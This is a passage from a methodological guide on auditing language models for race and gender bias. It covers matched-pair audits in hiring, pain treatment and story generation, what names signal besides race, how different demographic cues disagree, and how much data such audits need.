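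When the output is yes or no, each pair's difference is 1, 0 or −1, so only discordant pairs, those with different outputs, affect the total. If *b* of *n* pairs favour one group and *c* favour the other, the estimated gap is (*b* − *c*)/*n*. In Gao and colleagues' audit, GPT-3.5 Turbo returned yes only for the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only for the Black-named applicant in 443, a gap of 510 out of 24,024 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points.

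Because the gap is an average, effects in opposite directions cancel. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b favoured the White name in 1,382 pairs and the Black name in 1,421. Its gap is only −0.16 points, yet its decision changed in nearly 12 percent of pairs. Race may have little to do with this, since any change of name might change a close decision. Running the same profiles with two different White names would show how often the decision changes when the name changes but the implied race does not.

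Under this definition, a gap is specific to a particular pool of profiles and a particular way of writing the versions, so no single number measures how biased a model is. In An and colleagues' study, the same model with the same names had a wide gap for middling applicants and almost none for strong ones.

Finding a gap also doesn't establish its cause. Isley and colleagues trained a simple statistical predictor on 1,112 applications to the master's programme, using a language model's numerical summaries of the text to reproduce the admissions officers' scores, which ran from 4 to 20. The predictor gave female versions 0.67 points more than male versions of the same application. A predictor with more information about the applicants had almost no gap, which suggests that the officers were not the cause. The researchers suggest that the text summaries left out something relevant to admission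 that was correlated with gender, and the predictor used gender in its place.

They then added a known bias to the scores, raising men's by an average of *b* points and lowering women's by the same amount. In theory, this should increase the gap by 2*b* times the change in the predictor's estimate of the applicant's gender when the cues are altered. That change was 0.912 on a scale from 0 to 1. For *b* = 1, the predicted gap is −0.67 + 1.82, or 1.15 points in favour of men. The measured gaps matched the theory almost exactly. A predictor that can tell men from women this well learns nearly all of the bias in its training scores.

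### What the original applications could not show

Before altering any of the 801 real applications, Gaebler and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate them and then calculated impact ratios. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish these ratios. American regulators treat a ratio of 80 percent or lower as a warning sign.

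The results depended on the minimum rating the researchers set for selection. If an employer selected only applicants rated 5, women did better than men, and Black and Hispanic applicants did better than White ones, though with wide margins of error. With a minimum of 4, White applicants did better and the genders were about even. With a minimum of 3, all the groups were about even.

These results can't show whether the model is biased, because each group contained different people. Suppose a model selects 30 percent of the women and 20 percent of the men. The men's impact ratio is 0.67, well below the warning line, but the women may have had more teaching experience. An even ratio could also be misleading if the model marked down a group whose applicants were stronger. The eight versions remove this problem because every applicant appears once as a member of each group, with the same experience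 and interview answers.

In the matched audit, all eight models tended to rate the female versions somewhat higher than the male ones. They also generally rated Asian, Black and Hispanic versions higher than White ones, although the gaps were smaller in the two Mistral models. In the later version of the study, Gaebler and colleagues converted the gaps into differences in selection rates, which were a few percentage points and largest at the strictest threshold. The impact ratios for the original applicants looked much more alarming, since almost every model fell below 80 percent at one or more thresholds.

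Gaebler and colleagues repeated the audit on GPT-3.5 with four rewordings of the prompt, without the written summary, with résumés alone, and with an instruction to follow federal guidance on discrimination. They also moved the job to a mostly White district in West Virginia, in case the model was matching teachers to the diverse student body in Texas. The pattern persisted each time. They suspect that it comes from post-training intended to correct the opposite bias, but they did not test a model before and after such training.

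The researchers also tried hiding names and pronouns, the remedy many employers would think of first. When GPT-3.5 rated the original applications without them, the impact ratios hardly changed. The groups may really have differed in qualifications, or the model may still have picked up race and gender from the rest of the file, since an applicant's past jobs or way of speaking can be enough to reveal them. The researchers found that a simple predictor could infer both quite accurately from the redacted text.

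A matched audit measures only the effects of the cues it varies, so an auditor has to vary every cue of interest. If a hiring system deletes names before the model reads the file, an audit that changes only names will find no gap apart from noise. That result is correct about names, but the model could still mark people down for their dialect or for playing on a women's sports team.

### Hiring audits that disagree on direction

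Gao and colleagues ran the largest of these hiring audits on recent models. They gave each of fourteen models 24,024 pairs of profiles, four for each job posting, and asked whether to advance the applicant to a phone interview. The profiles in a pair differed only in the name, which was distinctively White in one and distinctively Black in the other. For thirteen of the models, they also compared men with women in 48,048 pairs. In the table, a positive gap means the model favoured White names or men, and the callback rate comes from the race comparison.

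| Model | Released | Callback rate | White minus Black (points) | Men minus women (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35 | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Nov. 2024 | 52% | −0.16 | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 40% | −0.37 | −0.03 |
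| GPT-oss-120b | Aug. 2025 | 13% | −0.16 | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Aug. 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct. 2025 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Nov. 2025 | 58% | −0.40 | not tested |
| Qwen3.5 397B | Feb. 2026 | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Gemma 4 31B | March 2026 | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

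GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model that clearly favoured White names, and the only one that clearly favoured men. Seven of the thirteen later models clearly favoured Black names. Gemini and Grok also tended to favour Black names, but their gaps were not statistically significant after correcting for testing fourteen models. The other four had no detectable gap. Most of the later models also favoured women.

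Gao and colleagues interpret this as a change between generations, in which early models reproduced the bias in human writing, post-training then pushed models past neutral, and the latest models are moving back. GPT-5.4 mini fits this explanation, since it has no detectable gap for race or gender, but GLM-5.1 came out a month later and has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names. The explanation also relies on a single model from 2023. The newer OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in the panel are mostly small, cheap ones, so the results may not carry over to those companies' strongest models.

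GPT-oss-120b called back 13 percent of applicants in the race comparison and 45 percent in the gender comparison, although both used the same prompt and settings. Gao and colleagues do not explain the difference. It doesn't bias the comparison within a pair, but it suggests that something besides the names changed between the two runs.

A more serious difficulty is that other audits of GPT-3.5 found different results. In the teaching study, the model favoured women and minority applicants by about the average amount for the eight models tested. An and colleagues found that it accepted women slightly more often than men among White, Black and Hispanic applicants, with little overall difference between White and Black names. Gaebler and colleagues used a version from January 2024, so an update may explain part of the disagreement. But the tasks also differed greatly. In one, the model judged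 a short structured profile with a single word. In another, it read a résumé and an interview transcript, and in the third, it wrote an email to someone it knew almost nothing about. The direction of the gap in one task evidently does not reliably predict its direction in another.

The other early studies disagree just as much. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude 2, another model from 2023, was more likely to say yes to women, non-binary people and people who were not White, and less likely to say yes to people over 60, across most of the 70 decisions. If there was a general shift between 2023 and 2024, Claude 2 already showed the later pattern. Telling the model that discrimination is illegal, or asking it to think about how to avoid discrimination before deciding, greatly reduced the gaps in both directions.

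An and colleagues found the opposite for one group. They collected over two million emails from five models, using 300 first names and 41 job descriptions, one of which named no job. For the seven jobs they tested on every model, men with Hispanic names had the lowest acceptance rate in three of the five models. The gap between the most and least accepted groups ranged from 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on the model.

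Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, simulated another kind of screening, in which a language model retrieves the résumés that best match a job. Some of the systems they tested discriminated significantly by gender and race, and Black men fared especially badly. These systems compare texts instead of writing a verdict, so post-training aimed at a chatbot's answers may not affect them in the same way. In a report for the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, Rozado (2026) had models choose between two candidates and then swapped the gender labels. Most models picked women slightly more often for promotions, university places and loans, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' results for gender.

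Recent evidence on chatbots that assess job applicants mostly shows small gaps in favour of women and Black applicants, or no gap. An employer can't assume that its own system fits this pattern. Gaebler and colleagues recommend auditing each use of a model separately, and the conflicting results for GPT-3.5 support this.

### An audit of pain treatment

Doctors in the United States give racial and ethnic minority patients less pain treatment than they give White patients, so a model trained on medical writing might do the same. Young and Matthews tested this in November 2026 with 17 models, running some in several configurations, such as with reasoning on and off. They used six cases of acute pain they had prepared and, for most of the models, 50 cases a clinician had written for an earlier dataset called Q-Pain. They presented each case with eight different patients, a man and a woman from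 each of four races, and signalled race by either stating it or using a name. They compared every other patient with a White man who had the same condition.

On the Q-Pain cases, the largest difference in assessed pain was 0.17 points on a scale from 0 to 10. None of the study's 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after a correction for the total number of tests. When the researchers corrected within each configuration instead, six differences remained significant, all favouring Black patients. For example, with reasoning on, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered opioids about 10 percentage points more often to Black patients than to White men.

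The evidence on pain ratings is stronger than the evidence on opioids. The ratings were precise enough to rule out a difference of even half a point on the Q-Pain cases, but the study could not rule out that some opioid differences were larger than ten percentage points. Nine of the 17 configurations that answered the Q-Pain cases also offered the White man an opioid at least 95 percent of the time. Few of the cases can have been close calls for those models, and bias is most likely to change a decision when the call is close.

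The models differed from one another far more than any one model's decisions differed between patients. The White man received the higher dose in 6 percent of one model's responses and 93 percent of another's. A hospital's choice of model could therefore affect a patient's dose much more than the patient's race does within any one model. A matched audit alone would not reveal this, because the audit gap is zero for a model that overprescribes to everyone equally.

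### When the outcome is a story

A matched audit can also measure the text a model generates instead of a decision. The researcher still matches the inputs, so the comparison is controlled, but the outcome is more like that of a representation count. As in other matched audits, the researcher needs no reference distribution.

In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models for short bedtime stories for a daughter or a son. They also varied the narrator across twelve roles, such as a mother, an uncle or a teacher, and the family's country of origin across 35 countries. They requested five stories for a daughter and five for a son for each combination of model, narrator and country. After removing refusals and failures, they had 62,873 stories.

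The word counts used published lists, some for agency (initiative and independence) and others for communion (warmth and care for others). After adjusting for narrator, country and model, stories for sons had 8.5 percent more agency words and 6.7 percent fewer communion words. Words for high assertiveness were 19 percent more common in sons' stories, and words for sociability were 14 percent less common. Career words were more than twice as common, but they appeared only 320 times in the whole collection, so that figure is weak evidence.

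The shift from communion towards agency appeared in all 15 models that produced enough usable stories, although in Mistral 7B it was too small to distinguish from chance. It was largest in Claude Sonnet 4.6, where the ratio of agency words to communion words was about 49 percent higher for sons than for daughters, compared with 16 percent overall. Models produced the shift in different ways. GPT-4.1 used about the same number of agency words for both but fewer communion words for sons, while Gemma 3 12B used more agency words for sons and kept communion words level.

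Since the researchers changed only the child's gender, they can say that it caused the change in vocabulary. They can be less certain that sons get bolder heroes, because the counts cover every character in a story, and a story for a daughter may have a boy as its hero. Three readers also compared 50 pairs of stories and mostly agreed about which story in a pair emphasized each quality more. Their judgements matched the word counts fairly well for communion, with a correlation of 0.67, but the researchers could not distinguish the correlations for agency (0.25) and ability (0.04) from zero. The finding that daughters' stories emphasize warmth more is therefore better supported than the finding that sons' stories show more initiative. Replacing the readers with a language model would not have helped much, since GPT Astra-6, the model the researchers tried as a judge, agreed with the readers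 only weakly.

Text is easier to turn into a number when it contains a decision. An and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 1,200 hand-labelled emails to separate acceptances from rejections, and it was almost always right. Before training, they removed the applicants' names so that the classifier could not learn to associate a name with a rejection. The same precaution makes sense for stories but is harder to take, because the child's gender may show in the pronouns, the hero's name and much of the plot.

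Two applicants with the same record should get the same hiring decision, but stories for two children needn't match, so a difference between stories also needs more interpretation. Muthukumarana and colleagues propose that when a parent mentions no interests, changing the child's gender should not systematically narrow the activities and roles offered. By that standard, a few percent more words about kindness in one set of stories is at most weak evidence of harm. Counting the main characters' occupations, or who solves the problem in the plot, would test the standard more directly.

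## What a name tells the model besides race or gender

Random assignment of names can show that the name changed the response, but not which of its associations caused the change. A reader who sees "Lakisha" on a résumé may infer that the applicant is a Black woman. The reader may also guess her age or her family's income, or notice that the name is unusual. A Hispanic name may suggest that the applicant was born abroad. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that names can mix ancestry or class with broader cultural cues.

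The audit gap between Lakisha and Emily reflects all of these differences together. Researchers call a difference other than the trait under study a confound if it changes along with that trait and could explain the result instead. Randomizing the names can't remove a confound, because the extra associations come with the name every time.

### Class and age in the names themselves

This problem first arose in audits of human employers and landlords. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) found 89 correspondence experiments since 1970 that had used names to signal race. Fewer than one in five had tested how people interpreted the names. More than a third had reused names from earlier lists, such as Bertrand and Mullainathan's.

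Gaddis chose names using birth records from New York State, which show the race and education of the mothers who chose each name. DaQuan and Jabari look equivalent by race, since about 92 percent of the children with either name had Black mothers. But 57 percent of the mothers who chose Jabari had at least some college education, compared with 13 percent of those who chose DaQuan.

Gaddis then asked 7,881 people online which race they associated with various names. For the quarter of Black names given by the least educated mothers, 91.8 percent of the answers were "Black", compared with 59.5 percent for the quarter given by the most educated. People read Black first names as Black 82.5 percent of the time with a surname such as Washington, and 66.5 percent of the time with one such as Walsh.

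It is sensible for auditors to pick the names that people most reliably read as Black, because this helps ensure that the cue works. But those names also tend to be ones that less educated mothers chose, so making the signal of race clearer also makes the signal of class stronger.

People infer social class from racially distinctive names. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) reports five surveys with 11,530 respondents in total. On average, respondents guessed that people with Black names had less education and lower incomes than people with White or Asian names, and that people with Hispanic names had even less education and lower incomes.

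A résumé states the applicant's education, which should reduce guessing about class. In the fifth survey, the researchers told respondents that a named person had a high school diploma, a bachelor's degree from a state university, or one from an Ivy League university. Respondents still placed people with Black names in a lower class than people with White names and the same education. The Ivy League degree shrank the difference considerably but did not remove it. The remaining difference doesn't necessarily mean respondents misjudged education, because class also covers things like family wealth. Crabtree and colleagues caution that they told respondents to think about class, whereas hiring managers get no such instruction.

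Some names signal class more strongly than others. *Signaling Class* (Gaddis 2023) collected 82,321 judgments of 636 full names. Class patterns in the birth records strongly affected the class people inferred from Black names, but had only a small effect for White names. Two audits that use "Black names" may therefore test quite different cues.

Names also suggest age. Johfre (2020), in *What Age Is in a Name?*, asked 830 people to guess ages from 228 first names. The average guesses ranged from 16 for Cayden to 66 for Deloris. The older a name sounded, the more likely people were to think it White. Leroy was the only name that sounded both clearly Black and over 40.

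The 228 names included all 36 first names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, and the Black names sounded significantly younger on average than the white names. Greg sounded about 39 and Jamal about 30, though Emily and Lakisha both sounded about 32. Johfre points out that employers in the original study could also judge age from the rest of the résumé, and that plenty of other evidence shows racial discrimination in hiring. The names signaled class only weakly in these ratings, perhaps because the question was about the parents' education.

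### When the reader is a model

Human ratings of names may not apply to a language model. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) compared human and model impressions of names while building *AgentFairBench*, a benchmark for decisions in hiring, lending and medical triage. They asked ten volunteers and four models what each of the benchmark's thirty names suggested, giving them no other information about the person.

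The volunteers and the models all identified the intended race every time, but they differed on class. The volunteers rated Black names as lower-status in 56 percent of their ratings. One model did so for 93 percent of the Black names, and a Qwen model did so for none. Neither the volunteers nor the models rated any White name as lower-status. The volunteers also assumed people with Hispanic names were foreign-born in 95 percent of ratings, so Morla and colleagues don't interpret any result for those names as an effect of race.

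Ten volunteers whom the researchers recruited themselves are not enough to show how people in general read these names. The differences among the models don't depend on the volunteers, and they matter more to an auditor. The same list of names can carry a strong class signal for one model and no visible one for another. If the two models show different audit gaps, class may be the reason as easily as race. Older models varied too. When Wang and colleagues prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet for people's socioeconomic status, its output was "lower-class" for 12 percent of Black people and 4 percent of White people.

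Nobody rated the benchmark's thirty names for age, which may matter because, surprisingly, White men's names received the lowest scores in hiring, where the audit found a reliable gap. Morla and colleagues don't explain this result, but they did look into pronunciation, since volunteers had rated White men's names the second hardest to say of the six groups. Removing the surname from the hardest name, Geoffrey Schroeder, didn't change the direction of three of the four results.

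Age is another possible explanation. Johfre's ratings of the first names on the list suggest average ages of about 40 for the White men, 37 for the White women, 35 for the Black men and 31 for the Black women. A model that preferred younger applicants would tend to rate the White men lower. This is a conjecture. The profiles describe each applicant's experience, and a model may not infer age from names as Johfre's participants did. But an audit that varies only the names can't rule it out.

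A preference for younger-sounding names would also conflict with another experiment. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) collected 300,000 answers from six models asked to fill a blank in a sentence with one of two first names. The models tended to prefer names that were less stereotypically male, older, more popular and more typically White. Gender had the largest effect, followed by age, popularity and race. The task did not involve decisions about people, and the preferences depended heavily on the sentence. Still, if age and popularity can affect a model's choices more than race does, a list of names that is unbalanced on either could by itself produce a gap.

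### Rare names and tokens

A name's rarity also affects the form in which a language model receives it. A program called a tokenizer first splits text into pieces, or tokens, from a fixed list. A common name is often one token, while a rare one is usually several. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, give the example of "Emily", which can be a single token, and "Emilee", which is split into "Emi" and "lee".

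Researchers ran nearly half a million first names from Florida voter records through 12 tokenizers. Among 7,469 of the more common names, 64.8 percent of White men's names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 12.1 percent of Black women's. Differences by race and gender remained after they adjusted for each name's frequency and length. A model can therefore receive one name as a single token and another, equally common and equally long, as several.

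To see whether this matters, Nayeem and Rafiei formed 200 pairs of names from the same race and gender group, with similar frequency and length. One name in each pair was a single token and the other was two or three. They then measured how probable different adjectives were as descriptions of the person, partway through the computation of three small models. In a hiring prompt, favourable adjectives were about 2 percentage points more probable for the single-token names. In a medical prompt, words such as "worried" and "ill" were also more probable for those names. This suggests that the models linked single-token names more strongly with whatever quality the prompt was about, rather than simply treating them more favourably.

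The effect was large in Qwen3-4B, small in Llama 3.1 8B and mixed in Ministral 3 3B. It also changed before the models produced any output, and by the last step the gaps for hiring and medicine had reversed. The study is good evidence that tokenization correlates with differences inside a model, but it doesn't show that tokenization changes who gets hired. Nayeem and Rafiei don't claim that tokenization causes the differences, because the single-token names may also have appeared more often in the models' training text.

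Earlier work did find an association between the number of tokens in a name and a model's answers. An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, used BERT, an early language model, to answer multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations. For each of 686 names, they recorded how often the model chose wrong answers containing a particular word, such as "violent". These patterns usually differed by race even among names with the same number of tokens. They also differed by number of tokens among names associated with the same race and gender. Tokenization therefore influenced BERT's answers but did not explain away the effect of race.

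GPT-2 and RoBERTa, another early model, gave weaker results in the same direction. "Nancy" is one token for BERT and two for GPT-2, so an auditor has to match names again for each tokenizer.

*Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Flash classified voters by race just as accurately when their surnames were missing from the census list. An auditor therefore can't assume that rare names will weaken the signal of race.

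### Different cues for the same group

If a gap is a response to everything a name suggests, another cue for the same group may produce a different gap, because it has different associations. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They used 14.8 million prompts in which a user asks for advice on whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what salary to request, or whether the way they were treated was illegal. The researchers chose questions whose right answer doesn't depend on race or gender, and limited the answers to "yes", "no" or a dollar figure. The models were GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

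They signalled the user's group in four ways:

- **Name:** a note in the style of a chatbot's memory gave the user's first name, which came from one of three published lists.
- **Explicit statement:** a similar note stated the user's race, gender or both.
- **Past conversation:** the prompt began with a real person's earlier exchanges with a chatbot.
- **Dialect:** the question itself was in African American English, so that "I have had" became "I done had".

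The dialect cue signals only race, and the comparison prompt is the same question in standard English. A distinctively White dialect would also have signaled region or class.

The researchers measured how much each cue shifted the answer to each question from the answer given without a cue. They then correlated these shifts between pairs of cues, across questions. A correlation of 1 would mean that two cues shifted the answers in the same pattern.

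| What the researchers compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same group, names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Same group, past conversations from different datasets | 0.92 |
| Same group, names and explicit statements | 0.84 |
| Same group, past conversations and other kinds of cue | 0.70 |
| Same group, dialect and other kinds of cue | 0.49 |
| Black and White versions of the same cue | 0.98 |

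The agreement between name lists doesn't show that they agree about the effect of race. Black and White names also changed the answers in nearly the same pattern, with a correlation of about 0.99, so most of the change must come from adding a note with a name in it, whatever the name is.

The gap between Black and White users is a more direct test. Names and past conversations mostly produced gaps close to zero, while dialect and explicit statements often produced larger ones. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two cues produced racial gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. The same was true of gender gaps in eight of the nine combinations.

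Tonneau and colleagues then treated the direction most cues agreed on as correct. By that standard, an audit with a single cue would get the direction wrong 32.4 percent of the time for race and 22.6 percent for gender. However, the majority of a handful of cues isn't necessarily right. With this many prompts, researchers can also distinguish very small gaps from zero, so some of the reversals may be between gaps too small to matter much in practice.

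One reason for the disagreement is that some cues signal race more clearly than others. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to infer the user's race, it identified Black users 99.3 percent of the time from an explicit statement and 9.7 percent of the time from dialect. For first names the figure was between 8.6 and 35.6 percent, depending on the list, and for past conversations it was below 2 percent. The model could answer "unknown" and saw no surname, which may explain why it did so much worse than the models that identified race from full names in *AgentFairBench* and in the teaching audit. A gap near zero for first names may partly mean that the model had not inferred the user's race.

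The cues also change how hard the prompt is to read. By a standard measure, dialect makes a question easier to read, while past conversations make the prompt harder. Reading difficulty predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and topic, even after adjustment for the user's race. OLMo 2 never identified dialect speakers as Black, yet it had the largest dialect gaps of the three models. Evidently, a model can treat dialect speakers differently without classifying them by race.

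Young and Matthews cite a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues as finding that language models make covertly racist decisions from dialect alone. An audit that changes only names would miss bias based on dialect.

Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*. They tested six cues on seven mostly older models, with tasks that included judging personal disputes and checking medical claims. Average responses correlated strongly across cues, but the differences between groups depended on the cue. Highly explicit cues produced more bias than subtler ones, as in Tamkin and colleagues' study.

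### Is class noise, or part of race?

Researchers disagree about whether the class signal in a name is an error to correct. Some think a study of race should treat class as noise. They would compare Black and White names that readers place in the same class, so that class can't explain the remaining gap. Gaddis found that the class readers infer varies greatly among Black names, which suggests that researchers could choose names that are better matched on class.

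On the other view, race partly consists of such associations. The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow describe race as a "bundle of sticks", meaning that it is made up of many elements. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues that an experiment can't isolate race from the social meanings that make it what it is. On this view, an employer who rejects Lakisha because her name makes her seem poor is discriminating by race, and class is not a rival explanation.

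The same objection has a statistical version. If a reader infers that an applicant is Black and therefore poor, perceived class is a result of perceived race, and holding perceived class fixed removes part of the effect the audit was meant to measure. Crabtree and colleagues set out both views and think the right choice depends on the study.

Readers may infer class from the particular name or from the race it suggests, and there is some survey evidence for each. Perceived class varies from one Black name to another. But in the largest of the five surveys that Crabtree and colleagues report, most White names ranked above most Black names in perceived class, and in another survey, stating the person's degree didn't close the gap. Choosing better names can probably reduce the class difference, but it may be hard to find enough of them to remove it.

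An invented example shows how the two views lead to different numbers. Suppose a model advances the following percentages of otherwise identical applicants.

| | Lower-class names | Higher-class names |
|---|---|---|
| White names | 44% | 47% |
| Black names | 40% | 46% |

An auditor who regards class as noise compares Black and White names of the same class, which gives gaps of 4 points and 1 point, an average of 2.5. An auditor who regards class as part of race weights each group's names by how common they are among real applicants. If 70 percent of Black applicants and 30 percent of White applicants have lower-class names, the model advances 41.8 percent of the Black applicants and 46.1 percent of the White ones, a gap of 4.3 points. Both figures are correct, but the first holds class constant and the second includes its effect.

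The gap might also be smaller for higher-class names because they are less clearly associated with race. People in Gaddis's 2017 survey recognized these names as Black much less often than lower-class names (59.5% versus 91.8%). If the model associates the names with Black applicants at the same rates, and treats applicants differently only when it makes that association, a gap of 4 points would shrink to about 2.6 (4 × 59.5 / 91.8) even if class had no effect. An auditor who matches names on class therefore has to check that the model still associates them with the intended race.

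For some purposes, it hardly matters what a model infers from a name. An applicant who loses an interview because of her name has lost it whether the model associated the name with being Black, being poor or neither. American employment law forbids treating applicants differently because of race, and it also restricts neutral practices that disproportionately exclude a racial group without a business need. A claim against a neutral practice doesn't require showing what the model inferred from the name, but an employer accused of treating applicants differently because of race might argue that the model responded to class.

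A claim about disproportionate exclusion depends on how many people have the names in question. According to Gaddis, only 18.9 percent of Black children born in New York State between 1994 and 2012 had a name that was more common among Black children than White ones. If a model lowers the selection rate for such names by 3 percentage points and has no other bias, the overall rate for Black applicants falls by about 0.6 points.

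### Choosing names and other cues

An auditor should decide which of these gaps to estimate before choosing any names, then pretest the names on the model under audit, which takes little effort. The auditor can ask the model, in separate sessions, what race, gender, class, age and birthplace it associates with each name. Morla and colleagues warn that this is somewhat circular, because the answers may reflect the same associations the audit is meant to measure. A model may also interpret a name differently when it comes with a full résumé, so it makes sense to repeat the questions with the base profile attached.

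Using many names per group keeps one odd name from deciding the result, as a single White man's name nearly did in the pain study. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a study of résumé screening, uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight groups. It gives men and women of the same race the same surname, so only the first name signals gender. But a longer list doesn't remove an association that most of its names share. If all forty Black names sound lower-class, averaging over them doesn't separate the effect of class from the effect of race.

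To control for rarity, the auditor can match names on frequency, length and the number of tokens in the model's tokenizer, if the developer makes it available. The auditor can also compare the model's responses to common and rare names within the same race. If those responses differ as much as responses to names of different races, rarity is a serious alternative explanation for the racial gap.

To cross class with race, an auditor uses lower-class and higher-class names for each race, as in the invented table. The auditor can also randomly vary a class signal elsewhere in the profile, such as the applicant's school. If the gap between Black and White names shrinks when the profile signals a privileged background, the model is probably treating the name as a signal of class. The same approach works for age, and Johfre recommends that researchers who signal race with names also state the person's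 age.

Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues and reporting the gap for each one and the range across them, instead of pooling the gaps into one figure. If the budget allows only a few cues, the auditor should start with those that will appear when the system is in use. For a résumé screener these might be names and schools, and for a chatbot, dialect and past conversations. When the cues give different results, the auditor should report an effect of names or of dialect rather than a general effect of race.

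## How many outputs or pairs are needed

After writing the prompts or choosing the names, a researcher has to decide how much data to collect. Researchers usually base that decision on statistical power, the probability that a study finds an effect of a given size when the effect is real. A study finds an effect when its result is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme less than 5 percent of the time. Most researchers aim for 80 percent power, and a study's detection floor is the smallest effect it can find with that power.

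EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About Statistical Power*, a guide for people who run experiments, describes two problems with underpowered studies. When such a study finds no effect, nobody can tell whether there is none or the study was too small to detect it. When it finds a significant effect, the estimate is probably too large, because only an overestimate is big enough to be significant.

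### Counting characters

Chen and colleagues collected 75 stories per occupation from each model. The standard error measures how far the share of women in one batch typically falls from the model's true share. If the true share in some occupation is 50 percent, the standard error for 75 stories is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 75), or 5.8 percentage points. About 95 percent of batches fall within 1.96 standard errors, or 11 points, of the true share, so a balanced model could easily write 42 women in one batch and 33 in the next.

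The number of independent outputs needed for 80 percent power is approximately

n = 7.85 × p(1 − p) / d²

where *p* is the reference share and *d* is the departure the researcher wants to detect. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², in which 1.96 comes from the 5 percent threshold and 0.84 from the 80 percent power. Detecting a 5-point departure from 50 percent takes about 780 stories, ten times as many as Chen and colleagues had for each occupation.

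Their 75 stories have a detection floor of about 16 points. If the true share of women were 55 percent, a batch of 75 stories would reveal the departure from 50 percent only about 14 percent of the time. Nearly all the batches that revealed it would show at least 61 percent women, so the estimated departure would be more than twice the real one. This hardly affects their main finding, since women made up at least 80 percent of the characters in many occupations, but it matters much more for claims about occupations where the share is near 50 percent.

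Comparing two models takes more data because both shares are uncertain. To detect a 5-point difference between two models near 50 percent, a researcher needs about 1,570 stories from each.

A small sample can be enough to detect a large difference. Zheng and colleagues had 30 stories about American chief executives from each model, and the model with the fewest women wrote women in 23 of them (77 percent). The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true shares reasonably compatible with that count, runs from 59 to 88 percent. The interval is wide, but all of it lies above women's share of the population. A model that wrote women in all 30 stories could still have a true share as low as 88 percent, so the samples are too small to rank the six models with much confidence.

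### Why a balanced model does not score zero

Sampling error makes an observed share too high or too low with about equal probability. A distance score ignores the sign of the error, so either kind raises the score of a model whose true share matches the reference. With two genders and equal shares as the reference, *HELM*'s demographic representation score is the absolute difference between the observed share of women and 0.5. If a researcher counts one character per story, a perfectly balanced model will score about 0.073 on average with 30 stories, 0.046 with 75 and 0.013 with 1,000.

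More groups make the problem worse. A model that gives eight racial groups equal chances will score about 0.12 in a sample of 75 characters. A reader who thinks of 0 as fair might mistake that score for moderate bias.

Averaging the scores over many occupations doesn't remove this error. The average of 106 scores from balanced sets of 75 stories is still about 0.046 instead of zero, though it varies less than a single score. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) identifies the same problem in several summaries of how much a model's performance differs between groups. It warns that developers may give up more accuracy than necessary to remove a disparity that is partly noise.

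A researcher can correct for this by simulating a balanced model with the same number of outputs and publishing its average score beside the real model's score. Reporting the signed difference for each group also avoids the problem, since positive and negative errors cancel over many samples.

### Many outputs from few prompts

All these calculations assume that outputs are independent. Stories written in separate sessions are independent samples of what a model does with one prompt, so a researcher who cares only about that prompt can use the formulas unchanged. But most published claims are about stories or jobs in general, and stories from the same prompt tend to resemble one another.

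The design effect measures how much information this resemblance costs. If a researcher collects *m* outputs from each prompt,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The intraclass correlation, ρ (rho), is 0 if outputs from the same prompt are no more alike than outputs from different prompts, and 1 if every output from a prompt gives the same result. The effective sample size is the total number of outputs divided by the design effect. It is the number of independent outputs that would carry as much information as the actual sample.

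Suppose a researcher writes ten prompts and collects 75 stories from each, with ρ = 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 74 × 0.1, or 8.4, so the 750 stories carry about as much information as 89 independent ones. More stories from the same ten prompts can never raise the effective sample size above 100. One story from each of 750 different prompts would take the same number of requests and give an effective sample size of 750.

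In practice, ρ can be far higher than 0.1. In van der Linden and colleagues' study, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every worker in a typical occupation the same gender. Thousands of profiles per job therefore give little more information than one profile would about how those models assign gender across occupations.

Chen and colleagues used a single prompt for all their stories and changed only the occupation. Their 7,950 stories per model therefore measure responses to that prompt well, but don't show how much another wording would change the result.

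Words in the same story aren't independent either, so researchers should treat each story as one observation when they calculate a margin of error for a word count.

### Why pairs need fewer requests

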